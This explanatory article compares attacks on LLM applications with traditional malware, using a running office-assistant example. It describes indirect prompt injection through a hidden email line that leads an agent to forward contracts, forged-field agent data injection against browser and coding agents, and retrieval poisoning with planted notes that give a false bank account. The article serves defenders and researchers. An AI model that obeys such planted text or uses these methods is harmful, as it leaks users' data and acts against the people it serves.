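# Prompt injection, jailbreaks, retrieval poisoning and agent abuse compared with traditional malware

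## How LLM applications and endpoint attacks work

Prompt injection, jailbreaks, retrieval poisoning and agent abuse are attacks that involve software built around large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. An LLM application is any software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply to answer a user or take an action, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a "copilot" inside office software. The attacker usually works through text that the model reads, and no malicious program has to reach the victim's computer.

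Traditional malware is harmful program code that has to reach a machine and run there. The security industry has spent decades building tools to catch it by recording files, running programs and network connections. Whether attacks through text are a separate layer of threat or familiar intrusion methods used against new software depends a good deal on how LLM applications and endpoints work.

### A request to an office assistant

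An office assistant built on an LLM might use an employee's access rights to read their email, search the company's files and send messages in their name. The employee might ask it to find out when the supplier will deliver the new laptops and tell the IT team.

The program around the model puts that sentence into a longer text before the model receives it. The text begins with the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, which set out what the assistant is for and what it must not do (for instance, write to anyone outside the company without asking). A list of available tools follows, then the employee's message. As the work goes on, the program adds passages from company files, the text of emails and whatever else the tools return. It splits all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives one long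 sequence of these numbers.

The context window is all the text available to the model for one reply. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, compares it to a "working memory", separate from the model's training data. The window includes the system prompt, every message, document and tool result, the descriptions of the tools, and the reply itself. Anthropic's current models have windows of up to a million tokens, about the length of several long novels. The program normally resends the whole conversation with each new request, so an email that the assistant opened early in a task is still part of the input many steps later, unless the program has cleared or summarised it.

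The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Developers add labels to mark who each part of the input came from, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model only ever deals with a "next token" and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

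### Tool calls, retrieval and agents

A language model only predicts text, so to let it do things like open a mailbox, the developer defines tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. A tool call is a piece of model output in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the developer's code, not the model, carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model receives the schema and the result but not the code. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation and usually return the result directly to the model, so the developer's program receives the record only afterwards.

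The laptop request might run like this:

1. The program sends the system prompt, the tool list and the employee's message to the model.
2. The model outputs a call to the file search tool, with "laptop delivery date" as the search words.
3. The program runs the search, adds the passages it finds to the context and sends everything to the model again.
4. The passages name the supplier but give no date, and the model outputs a call to the email tool. The program fetches the supplier's latest email and adds its full text.
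5. The email contains the date. The model outputs a call to the messaging tool, with the IT team as recipient and a short note as the text, and the program sends it.
6. The model outputs an ordinary sentence for the employee, with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Nothing in the loop itself requires a person to approve the message in step 5. That depends on whether the developer added a confirmation.

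The file search in steps 2 and 3 is an example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program searches a document store for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's context. Usually, the program has split the company's files into passages in advance and computed a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning. It does the same for the search words and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. Retrieval lets the assistant draw on far more material than any context window could hold. It also keeps the context short. Anthropic warns that a model's accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills.

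An agent is a model that works in a loop of this kind, choosing and using tools until a task is finished. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, from 2020 onward, retrieval and tool use turned models that only answered into systems that act over many steps. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop and sorts its inputs by how far a developer can trust them. Researchers generally trust the system prompt and the user's message. Tool results are untrusted because outsiders can influence them, since anyone can send the employee an email. Retrieved documents fall in between, since most studies treat them as safe but some do not. All of these inputs appear together in the context window.

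The tools often come from other companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting LLM applications to tools and data, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025) divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application, here the office assistant. A server is a program that provides tools, and the assistant might use one for mail, another for files and a third for messages. The host creates a client, which is a connection, for each server. The host also withholds the full conversation from the servers, enforces permissions and prevents one server from seeing into another.

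The Model Context Protocol documentation describes an exchange in which the host requests a list of tools from every server and merges the lists into one registry for the model. When the model outputs a tool call, the host routes it to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. A server therefore cannot read the whole conversation, but its results become part of it. The server's author also writes the tool descriptions, which go into the same context window.

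MCP is now widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits when it released a new version of the standard in July 2026. Downloads overstate use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the figure gives an idea of the scale. In the new version, every request to a remote server is a self-contained, ordinary web request with the tool's name in its header, so a network gateway can route or refuse a call by tool name without opening the message. The inputs, such as the text of the note to the IT team, are in the body.

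### Malware and the intrusions around it

An endpoint is a computer at the edge of a network where people or programs do their work, such as a laptop or a server. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) defines malware as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise compromise the victim's system. The guide already described a shift from malware that spread fast and was easy to notice to malware that spread slowly and gathered information over long periods.

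Ransomware is malware that encrypts the files on a device so that nobody can use them. The attacker then demands payment to decrypt them. According to the *#StopRansomware Guide* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), many attackers now also copy the data first and threaten to publish it, which the agency calls "double extortion". Some skip the encryption altogether. Many variants also look for backups and delete or encrypt those they can reach.

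An attacker with a working login can carry out much of an intrusion without malware. CISA lists compromised credentials among the common ways in, along with phishing and flaws in internet-facing systems. Besides passwords, attackers use other stolen credentials. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, includes password hashes (the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords), access tokens that applications use to sign in to one another, and browser session cookies. A stolen cookie can get an attacker past some forms of multi-factor authentication because the session has already passed the check.

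Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first compromised machine or account to others. According to MITRE, intruders may install their own remote-access tools or use legitimate credentials with the operating system's built-in tools, and the second approach may be stealthier. Intruders can use the same remote desktop software that administrators use to operate distant computers. Some plant malicious code in files on a shared drive and wait for other users to open them.

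Once inside, an attacker generally needs a channel for sending orders and receiving results, called command and control. Attackers try to make this channel resemble normal traffic. MITRE lists channels hidden in web requests, email and the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates site names into network addresses. Others run through popular websites and cloud services that the victim's machines contact every day. For instance, the attacker might leave the next instruction in a forum comment for the malware to collect.

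### How defenders find malware

In the oldest detection method, antivirus software compares the contents of files with signatures of known malware. A signature can be a distinctive run of bytes or a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a formula such as SHA-256 computes from the entire file. A match is strong evidence that a file is malicious. But changing a single byte gives the file a new hash, and no signature exists for malware that no one has analysed yet.

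Behaviour rules apply to events. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes how Wazuh, a widely used monitoring platform, applies them. Small programs on each machine forward its logs to a central manager, which decodes every event, checks it against predefined rules and raises an alert when one matches. A simple rule might count failed logins and raise an alert above a threshold. Such rules work well for known patterns, but what they catch depends on what the rule writers thought to include.

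Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software continuously records activity on each computer and flags or stops suspicious behaviour. *LEGION* (2026), a test of how well AI agents investigate security incidents, includes queries for CrowdStrike Falcon, a commercial EDR product, that give a fair picture of what these records contain. An analyst can retrieve a machine's process tree, which shows which program started which, or find every computer that ran a file with a given hash. Other queries search the commands that launched programs, or list software installations and USB connections chronologically. Ransomware leaves clear traces in this data. The signals listed in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) include a process writing files at a volume consistent with an encryption loop, and the deletion of backup snapshots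 shortly before mass encryption.

Network monitoring tracks which machines contact each other, when, how much data they exchange and, where encryption allows, what the data contains. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) draws on a security operations centre, a team that monitors networks for client organisations, whose sensors covered between 100,000 and 200,000 addresses and roughly 1 to 10 million connections a day. Its staff updated the detection rules daily and switched off those that produced too many false alarms for the protection they gave. A defender can therefore have a rule for an attack and still receive no alert.

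Organisations usually collect logs and alerts from these sources in a security information and event management (SIEM) system. Analysts can then connect events that may each look harmless on their own, such as a strange login and a burst of file writes.

### Where the four attacks enter the office assistant

An attacker can put text in several places to reach the office assistant, and the four attacks differ partly in which place they use. The term "agent abuse" covers two quite different situations, depending on whose agent it is.

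| Attack | What it is | Where it enters the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Getting a model to act on attacker text that the application placed in its context | Directly, through the message box, if the attacker is the one typing; indirectly, through an email or file that the assistant opens |
| Jailbreak | An input that makes a model do what its training or its provider's rules would have it refuse | Usually the message box, from a user who wants forbidden output |
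| Retrieval poisoning | Planting documents in a searched store so that they change the model's answer or actions | The company's files, before anyone asks a question |
| Agent abuse: hijacked agent | Steering a victim's own agent with attacker text | Emails, files or tool descriptions, with the harm done through the messaging tool |
| Agent abuse: misused agent | Running an agent as a tool against others | Nowhere in the assistant; the attacker runs a separate agent and aims it at the company |

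The labels overlap because some describe how an attack gets in and others describe its result. Suppose the supplier's email about the laptops contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the employee's contracts to an outside address. That line is an indirect prompt injection. If the assistant sends the contracts, it has become a hijacked agent. If the same line were in a shared document and worded so that the file search would retrieve it, it would also be retrieval poisoning. In memory poisoning, attacker text gets into the notes that some assistants save between sessions and reappears in later conversations.

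Published classifications group these attacks differently. Wang and colleagues treat poisoned retrieval content as a separate category, supply-chain injection, alongside direct and indirect injection, and they leave jailbreaks out of their survey. Xu and colleagues separate indirect injection, jailbreaking and poisoning, and classify tool-calling failures under an agent's interaction with its surroundings. The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, from the security company Intrinsec, lists direct injection and jailbreaks in one row of its threat table but gives them separate identifiers from ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. It lists tool abuse only for deployments that can take actions, which include the office assistant because it can send messages.

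## Prompt injection

The hidden line in the supplier's email can work because the application puts it into the same context window as the employee's request. This is an indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves text in something the application reads later. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application.

### Where the term comes from

Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples of direct prompt injection on Twitter in September 2022. He asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the directions and write something else, and GPT-3 did. On 12 September the software developer Simon Willison named the trick after SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

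The terms "direct injection" and "jailbreak" have never been used consistently. Google, for example, describes direct injection as a user "jailbreaking" a chatbot. The two are easier to tell apart by what they target. A direct injection overrides the application developer's instructions, while a jailbreak gets past refusals that come from the model's training or its provider's rules.

A person who injects text into their own chat session can usually reach only what that session could already reach. Indirect injection, which Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper *Not what you've signed up for*, is more serious. The attacker places text on a web page or in a message, without touching the application. When the application retrieves that text while working for someone else, the attacker gains some control over whatever the application can do for that person.

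### An injection in the supplier's email

Suppose an attacker sends the office employee an email that looks like part of the correspondence about the laptops. The visible part gives a plausible delivery date. Below it, in white type on a white background, the attacker has written an instruction for the assistant to find the employee's contracts and forward them to an outside address. Nothing happens when the email arrives, and the employee may never open it.

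The attack begins when the employee asks about the laptops. The model outputs a call to the email tool, and the program fetches the message and adds its text to the context. If the program strips the formatting, the white sentence becomes ordinary text beside the delivery date. The context window holds one request from the employee and another from the attacker, and the model computes its next token from both. If the model outputs a search for contracts, the program runs it with the employee's access rights, because nothing in a tool call shows which sentence led to it. A second call sends the files. The model then gives the delivery date and notifies the IT team, so the task looks finished to the employee.

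The attempt can fail at several points. The model may ignore the sentence or warn the employee about it. The developer may have required confirmation for every outgoing message, or the messaging tool may refuse outside addresses.

The format of a web page affects how often models follow injected text. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, gave 13 models web pages that contained real injections and asked for summaries. The models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on the original HTML, which still contained signs that the text was hidden. Part of the gap arose because many HTML pages were too long for the smaller models and produced errors.

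In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a test for the security company Forcepoint on a target closer to the office assistant, a single email summariser with no safeguards. Gibney set the criteria for success before running the test, and the hidden text worked every time. A summariser without safeguards is about the easiest target available, so the test shows that the mechanism works but gives little idea of how often it would succeed against a commercial product.

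Injected instructions can also appear in an image. Willison describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which accepts screenshots. The screenshot contained words too faint for a person to notice, and the model treated them as instructions.

### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Programs send commands to databases in SQL. A carelessly written website might build a command by pasting a visitor's search term into it. The database reads the result as one string, so a quotation mark in the search term can end the data early and cause the database to run the rest of the visitor's text as a command.

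Parameterised queries fix this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the search term separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats the term as a value whatever characters it contains. SQL injection became public knowledge in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, according to David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and better defaults have since made it rare on websites.

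In the December 2025 post, David C argues that developers who know this history tend to draw the wrong lesson from it. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection because data ends up as an instruction in both. One of the post's examples is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. A parameterised query works because the database engine handles commands and values differently, but a language model uses all its input to predict the next token, so the developer has no separate channel for the CV. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

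The post suggests comparing the model to a confused deputy instead, meaning a component that someone without its privileges tricks into using them. The office assistant fits this description well because the sender of the email cannot open the employee's contracts but can use the email to get the assistant to open them. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. But a model's output does not reliably show whose text produced it, so David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

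Security then depends on what the deputy can do. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. The post also passes on a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the office assistant from sending the contracts. But once the assistant had opened the supplier's email, the rule would also stop it from messaging the IT team, which was half of what the employee wanted.

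### Training models to rank instructions

A model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, but it could learn one in training, as it learns French grammar. Developers can train it on examples in which the system prompt takes priority over the user's message and text from a tool result has no authority. They can also mark each part of the input with special tokens that outsiders cannot easily produce. Security researchers call this model hardening, and all current commercial models have been through some version of it.

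The evidence for hardening is better than one might expect from the deputy argument. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injections planted in the data. The agent had no defences beyond the model's training, and 0.2% of 935 attempts to inject an instruction succeeded. A separate injection-detection filter caught only 34.9% of the same attempts, so most of the resistance came from the training.

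David C's post lists training among several methods that reduce risk by laying a concept of "instruction" and "data" over a technology without one. The disagreement is over how much protection a low attack success rate gives. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker against a parameterised query, but an attacker facing a hardened model can reword the text and try again. The 935 attempts in AgentDojo came from an existing set that nobody had tuned against GPT-5.2.

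Hardening also covers only the boundary that developers trained for, which is the one between instructions and everything else.

### Agent data injection

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues published an attack they call agent data injection. The attacker gives the agent false information instead of instructions, disguised as a fact the agent has reason to trust, such as the sender of an email or the result of an earlier tool call. The agent then continues the user's task using the false information.

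Their definition divides the data into trusted and untrusted. Trusted data comes from the tool itself, like the sender field that a mail system fills in. Untrusted data is whatever outsiders can write, like the body of the email. Let I stand for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. The sign ≈ means that the model gives almost the same output in both cases.

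- Instruction injection: LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U)). The model behaves as if the attacker's text had been among the instructions.
- Agent data injection: LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U)). The model behaves as if the tool had vouched for the attacker's text.

The technique relies on delimiters, the punctuation that marks where each field starts and stops. Tools often return results in JSON, which uses quotation marks and braces for this. In the office example, the attacker's email might contain characters that look like the end of that message and the start of another, apparently from the head of IT, saying that the team has a new address. The mail system handles this as one email, but the model may treat it as two and send the laptop note to the attacker.

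So far this resembles SQL injection, but databases follow exact rules, and programmers learned to make a dangerous quotation mark harmless by escaping it, usually with a backslash. Models are less exact. With GPT-5.2, forged fields succeeded in 41.8% of tests with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly quotation marks and 38.8% with dollar signs. Whether the forged record looked complete mattered more. Across the study's six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, complete forgeries in JSON succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time and incomplete ones 11.8% to 20.0%.

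Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on products in use.

One attack made browser agents click the wrong button. These agents turn a web page into a numbered list of elements, and the model chooses a number to click. Researchers wrote a product review containing what looked like another list entry, a "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. An agent asked to summarise the reviews tried to click "Read More" and bought the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission before clicking, but its message did not identify the element.

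The second targeted coding agents on GitHub. A developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a discussion. The attacker has already posted a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment, with the maintainer's name and role, recommending a harmful command as the fix. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all treated the fake comment as real. They ask the developer before running a command, but the explanation they show is based on the fake comment, so it looks sound.

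The third attack forged part of the agent's history. An outside contributor proposes a code change, and the developer asks the agent to review it and merge it if it is safe. The contributor's description of the change contains a fake tool call that appears to fetch the code, followed by a fake result showing something harmless. The agent reviews the fake result and moves to merge the real code, which it has never fetched. The same three coding agents were vulnerable.

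An attacker has to know the format in which the agent packs its data. If the software runs on the user's machine, the attacker can run a copy to find the format. Formats on a provider's servers are harder to obtain. Choi told The Hacker News that the team extracted them with a jailbreak, and that the effort varied across GPT, Claude and Gemini. Choi added that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack is valid but had not told the team of any fix. Nobody has publicly reported criminals using the attack.

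The same GPT-5.2 agent that resisted nearly all of the 935 planted instructions failed to resist 49.1% of 108 data injections. This is strong evidence against relying on the ranking of instructions, because the attacker's text contained no instruction to rank. The filter that had caught a third of the planted instructions caught none of the data injections. One defence, which tracks where every value came from, stopped all of them but cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 86.5% to 36.5%. Choi and colleagues suggest that developers could extend the training to separate trusted from untrusted data as well. That might lower the success rate of data injections, as the training did for planted instructions.

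Whether this is still prompt injection depends on the definition. It is not if the attacker's text has to work as an instruction, as it does in the CV example. Choi and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection, and it also fits the wider definition, in which a model acts on attacker text in its context. But the wider definition can be too broad. If the supplier lies about the delivery date and the assistant repeats the lie, the assistant has acted on text from an outsider, but a careful human colleague would have done the same.

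A useful test for prompt injection is whether the text gains authority that its author does not have. A false date in a supplier's email is still only the supplier's claim, but a forged message from the head of IT gains authority its sender lacks, and so does a hidden line that the model treats as the employee's request. Some cases are still hard to classify. Willison (2026) agreed in August that one recent exploit was "more of a confused environment attack", because the agent's environment caused the failure.

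### Attempts on the open web

Several teams have searched the public web for injections. Google scanned Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. It searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to separate actual attempts from articles about prompt injection, and had people check the results. Many of the attempts were pranks, such as a hidden request that AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners wanted to improve the summaries of their pages, promote a business or keep AI systems away. One tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

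Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files, most of which looked like experiments by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the size of that growth is hard to judge. Google expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated.

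Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 archive, 1.2 billion addresses, for nearly 4,000 phrases and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Comments and other user contributions, where one would expect an outsider to plant an attack on a site's visitors, accounted for 1.8%.

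Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. More than half were attempts to make a model produce garbage, for example by asking for random numbers. Thousands more were meant to protect content from reuse or to expose bots. Only 13 were attempts to steal data, and nine of those asked only for the system prompt. Another 157 were attempts to get a model to run a command. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

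Security companies have described the same activity in more alarming terms. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, presents 12 cases and 22 techniques from the company's own monitoring. The most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The report does not give the totals behind these percentages.

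Besides the 12 cases, the report describes a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising checker approve the advertisement, hidden in different ways in case some failed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed checker.

One of the 12 cases is the website of Eric Bailey, a designer who hides an instruction after each blog post for models to print the word "cabbage" an enormous number of times. Bailey says publicly that the aim is to make it expensive for AI companies to scrape the site's writing without consent. Unit 42 rates the case as low severity. Its article also opens with an instruction for AI agents not to follow the commands it reproduces.

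*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) reports Forcepoint's findings. One payload contains steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the same page is among Unit 42's 12 cases. Another directs donations to a payment link, and a third contains a command that would delete what appears to be a backup folder. A fourth is a request for a secret API key, though it also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in hacking competitions. Others are hard to take seriously. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to include the word "cows" and a credit for the site's author in summaries, and one is labeled "AI funnies".

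Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique and that shared wording across sites points to organised tooling. The ten pages don't show that any agent followed the injected instructions. The shared wording also has a simpler explanation, since anyone can copy well-known phrases from an article on the subject. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates cover 95% of the injections in their collection, mostly variations on a few such phrases.

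These searches would miss a careful attacker. They rely on known phrases, mostly in English, and a site can show its injection to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and emails like the one to the office employee.

### How often injections succeed against current models

Developers of the largest models now publish injection success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. The rates vary greatly with the setting and the number of attempts.

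| Test | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real injections from the web, page summaries (Khodayari and colleagues) | Commercial closed models | 800 runs in total | 0.6% |
| Planted instructions in AgentDojo (Choi and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 935 attacks | 0.2% |
| Planted data in AgentDojo (Choi and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 108 attacks | 49.1% |
| Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |
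| Graphical interface, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 57.1% |
| Coding, attacks adapted to the target | Claude Fable 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as VentureBeat reported them. The model withstood every attack in a coding environment, where it has narrow tasks and predictable inputs, but failed more often than not in a graphical interface, where it works from whatever is on the screen.

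The success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 30, so some scenarios must have withstood every attempt while others failed quickly. A low average success rate can therefore hide a few situations in which defenses fail almost every time.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 followed in June. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adapted attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The consultancy does not make clear whether 0.41% is the rate per attempt or per scenario, which makes a large difference. If it is per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 56%.

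The card's summary also reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security-testing company. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, nevertheless lists weaker resistance to prompt injection among the card's regressions and argues that a reassuring headline obscures it. Both may be right, because Anthropic places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on its coding and computer-use safety tests, so the new model could be better than one and worse than the other.

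An outsider with only an email address can make 200 attempts at almost no cost, but may be noticed. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their text against the real system, and that failed tool calls in its logs may reveal them while they do.

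## Poisoned retrieval and memory

Text hidden in an email reaches the model only if the assistant opens that email, while text planted in a searched document store can reach it months later, when any employee asks a question on the right subject. But the store may hold millions of passages and the search returns only a few, so the attacker's passage has to rank among those few.

### How the search ranks passages

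The file search compares a vector for the question with a vector for each stored passage. An embedding model, a type of neural network, produces these vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the network until texts on the same subject have vectors that point in similar directions.

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a question vector q and a passage vector p:

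cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The dot product q · p multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. The vertical bars mean the length of a vector. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a cosine near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with the question at (0.6, 0.8), one passage at (0.8, 0.6) and another at (0.8, −0.6). All three have length 1, so the dot product is also the cosine. The first passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Some systems use the dot product without dividing by the lengths.

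The program then copies the k highest-scoring passages (k is a small number, such as five) into the context window. The score measures how closely the subjects match, so the program doesn't account for whether a passage is true or who wrote it unless the developer adds a separate check.

### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, presented the first attack designed for this kind of search. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants a few short texts in the store. Each text has to meet two conditions:

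- **Retrieval condition.** The text must be among the top k passages for the question.
- **Generation condition.** A model that reads the text as its only context must give the attacker's answer.

The two requirements can conflict, because a text identical to the question would rank at the top but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore combined the question with a passage of about 30 words that asserts the false answer. A language model writes the passage. The attacker then checks that a model reading it gives the false answer, and asks for another version if it doesn't. The attacker doesn't need to see the store, the search software or the victim's model.

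In the office example, suppose an employee asks which bank account the company uses to pay its laptop supplier. An attacker has put five short notes with a false account number on a shared drive. The scores below are invented.

| Rank | Passage | Similarity | In the context when k = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted note A | 0.93 | Yes |
| 2 | Planted note B | 0.91 | Yes |
| 3 | Planted note C | 0.90 | Yes |
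| 4 | Planted note D | 0.88 | Yes |
| 5 | Payment clause of the supplier's contract | 0.82 | Yes |
| 6 | Finance department's supplier list | 0.79 | No |
| 7 | Planted note E | 0.78 | No |
| 8 | Last year's invoice | 0.74 | No |
| 9 | Purchasing policy | 0.71 | No |
| 10 | Email about a late payment | 0.66 | No |

The planted notes score well because they repeat the question, which a contract normally wouldn't do. Four of them meet the retrieval condition, so the model reads four passages with the false account number and one with the real one, and nothing in the context explains why the false version is more common. If the developer raised k to ten, the model would read all five genuine passages alongside the five planted ones they contradict.

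### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public question-answering datasets with 2.7 to 8.8 million passages each. They chose 100 factual questions from each dataset, then generated a false answer and planted five texts for each question. With k = 5 and Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in Natural Questions, 99% in HotpotQA and 91% in MS MARCO. Without the attack, it answered 70% to 83% correctly. Results were similar with seven other models of the time, and with cosine similarity in place of the dot product.

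Two of the comparisons show that both conditions matter. Texts that contained only the question nearly always reached the context but produced the false answer in 2% to 6% of cases. Texts that contained only the false passage produced it 69% of the time on Natural Questions and 57% on MS MARCO, where the search missed more than half of them. On HotpotQA, the search found almost all of these texts, and they always produced the false answer.

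The attack was weaker in settings further from this design. Success fell when k exceeded the number of planted texts, because genuine passages filled the remaining places. Against an agent that wrote its own searches, the success rates fell to 72%, 58% and 52%, probably in part because the agent did not search for the exact question the attacker had copied.

The 2024 figures probably reflect a setup that favoured the attacker. The attacker knew the wording of the question, could fill every place in the context, and targeted models that are now about three years old.

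### What later studies changed

Planting five texts per question is difficult for an attacker who can edit only one page. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one and reported better results than earlier attacks. To outweigh the genuine passages around it, the planted text presents the correct answer as out of date and the false one as the latest information. A workplace example would be a planted note saying that a supplier has changed banks.

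Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) took a more direct approach in *DenialRAG*. Earlier attackers had mostly avoided naming the correct answer, believing it would remind the model of what it had learned in training. The DenialRAG text, at most 100 words long, names the correct answer, denies it and offers a reason to prefer the false one. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared it with four earlier single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors. DenialRAG worked best on Mistral-7B, a small open model, while other attacks did better on some of the rest. No attack was strongest on every model, so a success rate on one model is a poor guide to success on another. Zhurekbay and colleagues also point to evidence that stronger, more recent models may check retrieved claims against their own knowledge more aggressively. That would help with public facts, but a model has no knowledge of its own about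 a company's supplier accounts.

Search has also become harder to fool. Many systems now split documents into chunks and use a reranker, a second model that scores the question together with each candidate chunk and reorders the list. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity score survives splitting by dividing its best chunk's score by the whole document's score. At the smallest chunk size they tested, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG documents was 0.32. Rerankers reliably promoted only chunks with a ratio of at least 0.70, and none of the 100 PoisonedRAG documents reached that.

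Nie and colleagues then built an attack that makes each chunk self-contained, and its median was 0.81. The main version requires an open model similar to the victim's reranker, so it takes more skill than copying out a question. *Confundo* (2026) also states that older attacks work only when the system does not need to preprocess the document, for example because it is short. The original PoisonedRAG texts were short enough to fit in a single chunk. Splitting is therefore a much bigger obstacle for an attacker who has to hide the text in a long article than for one who can add a short entry to a company wiki.

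### Defences against planted text

Zou and colleagues tried several simple defences. Rewording the employee's question before the search lowered the attack's success rates from 97%, 99% and 91% to 87%, 93% and 79%. Deleting duplicate texts changed nothing because the planted texts were all worded differently. A third defence measured perplexity, which is how unlikely a piece of writing is according to a language model. It could not separate planted texts from genuine ones because a language model had written the planted texts in fluent prose.

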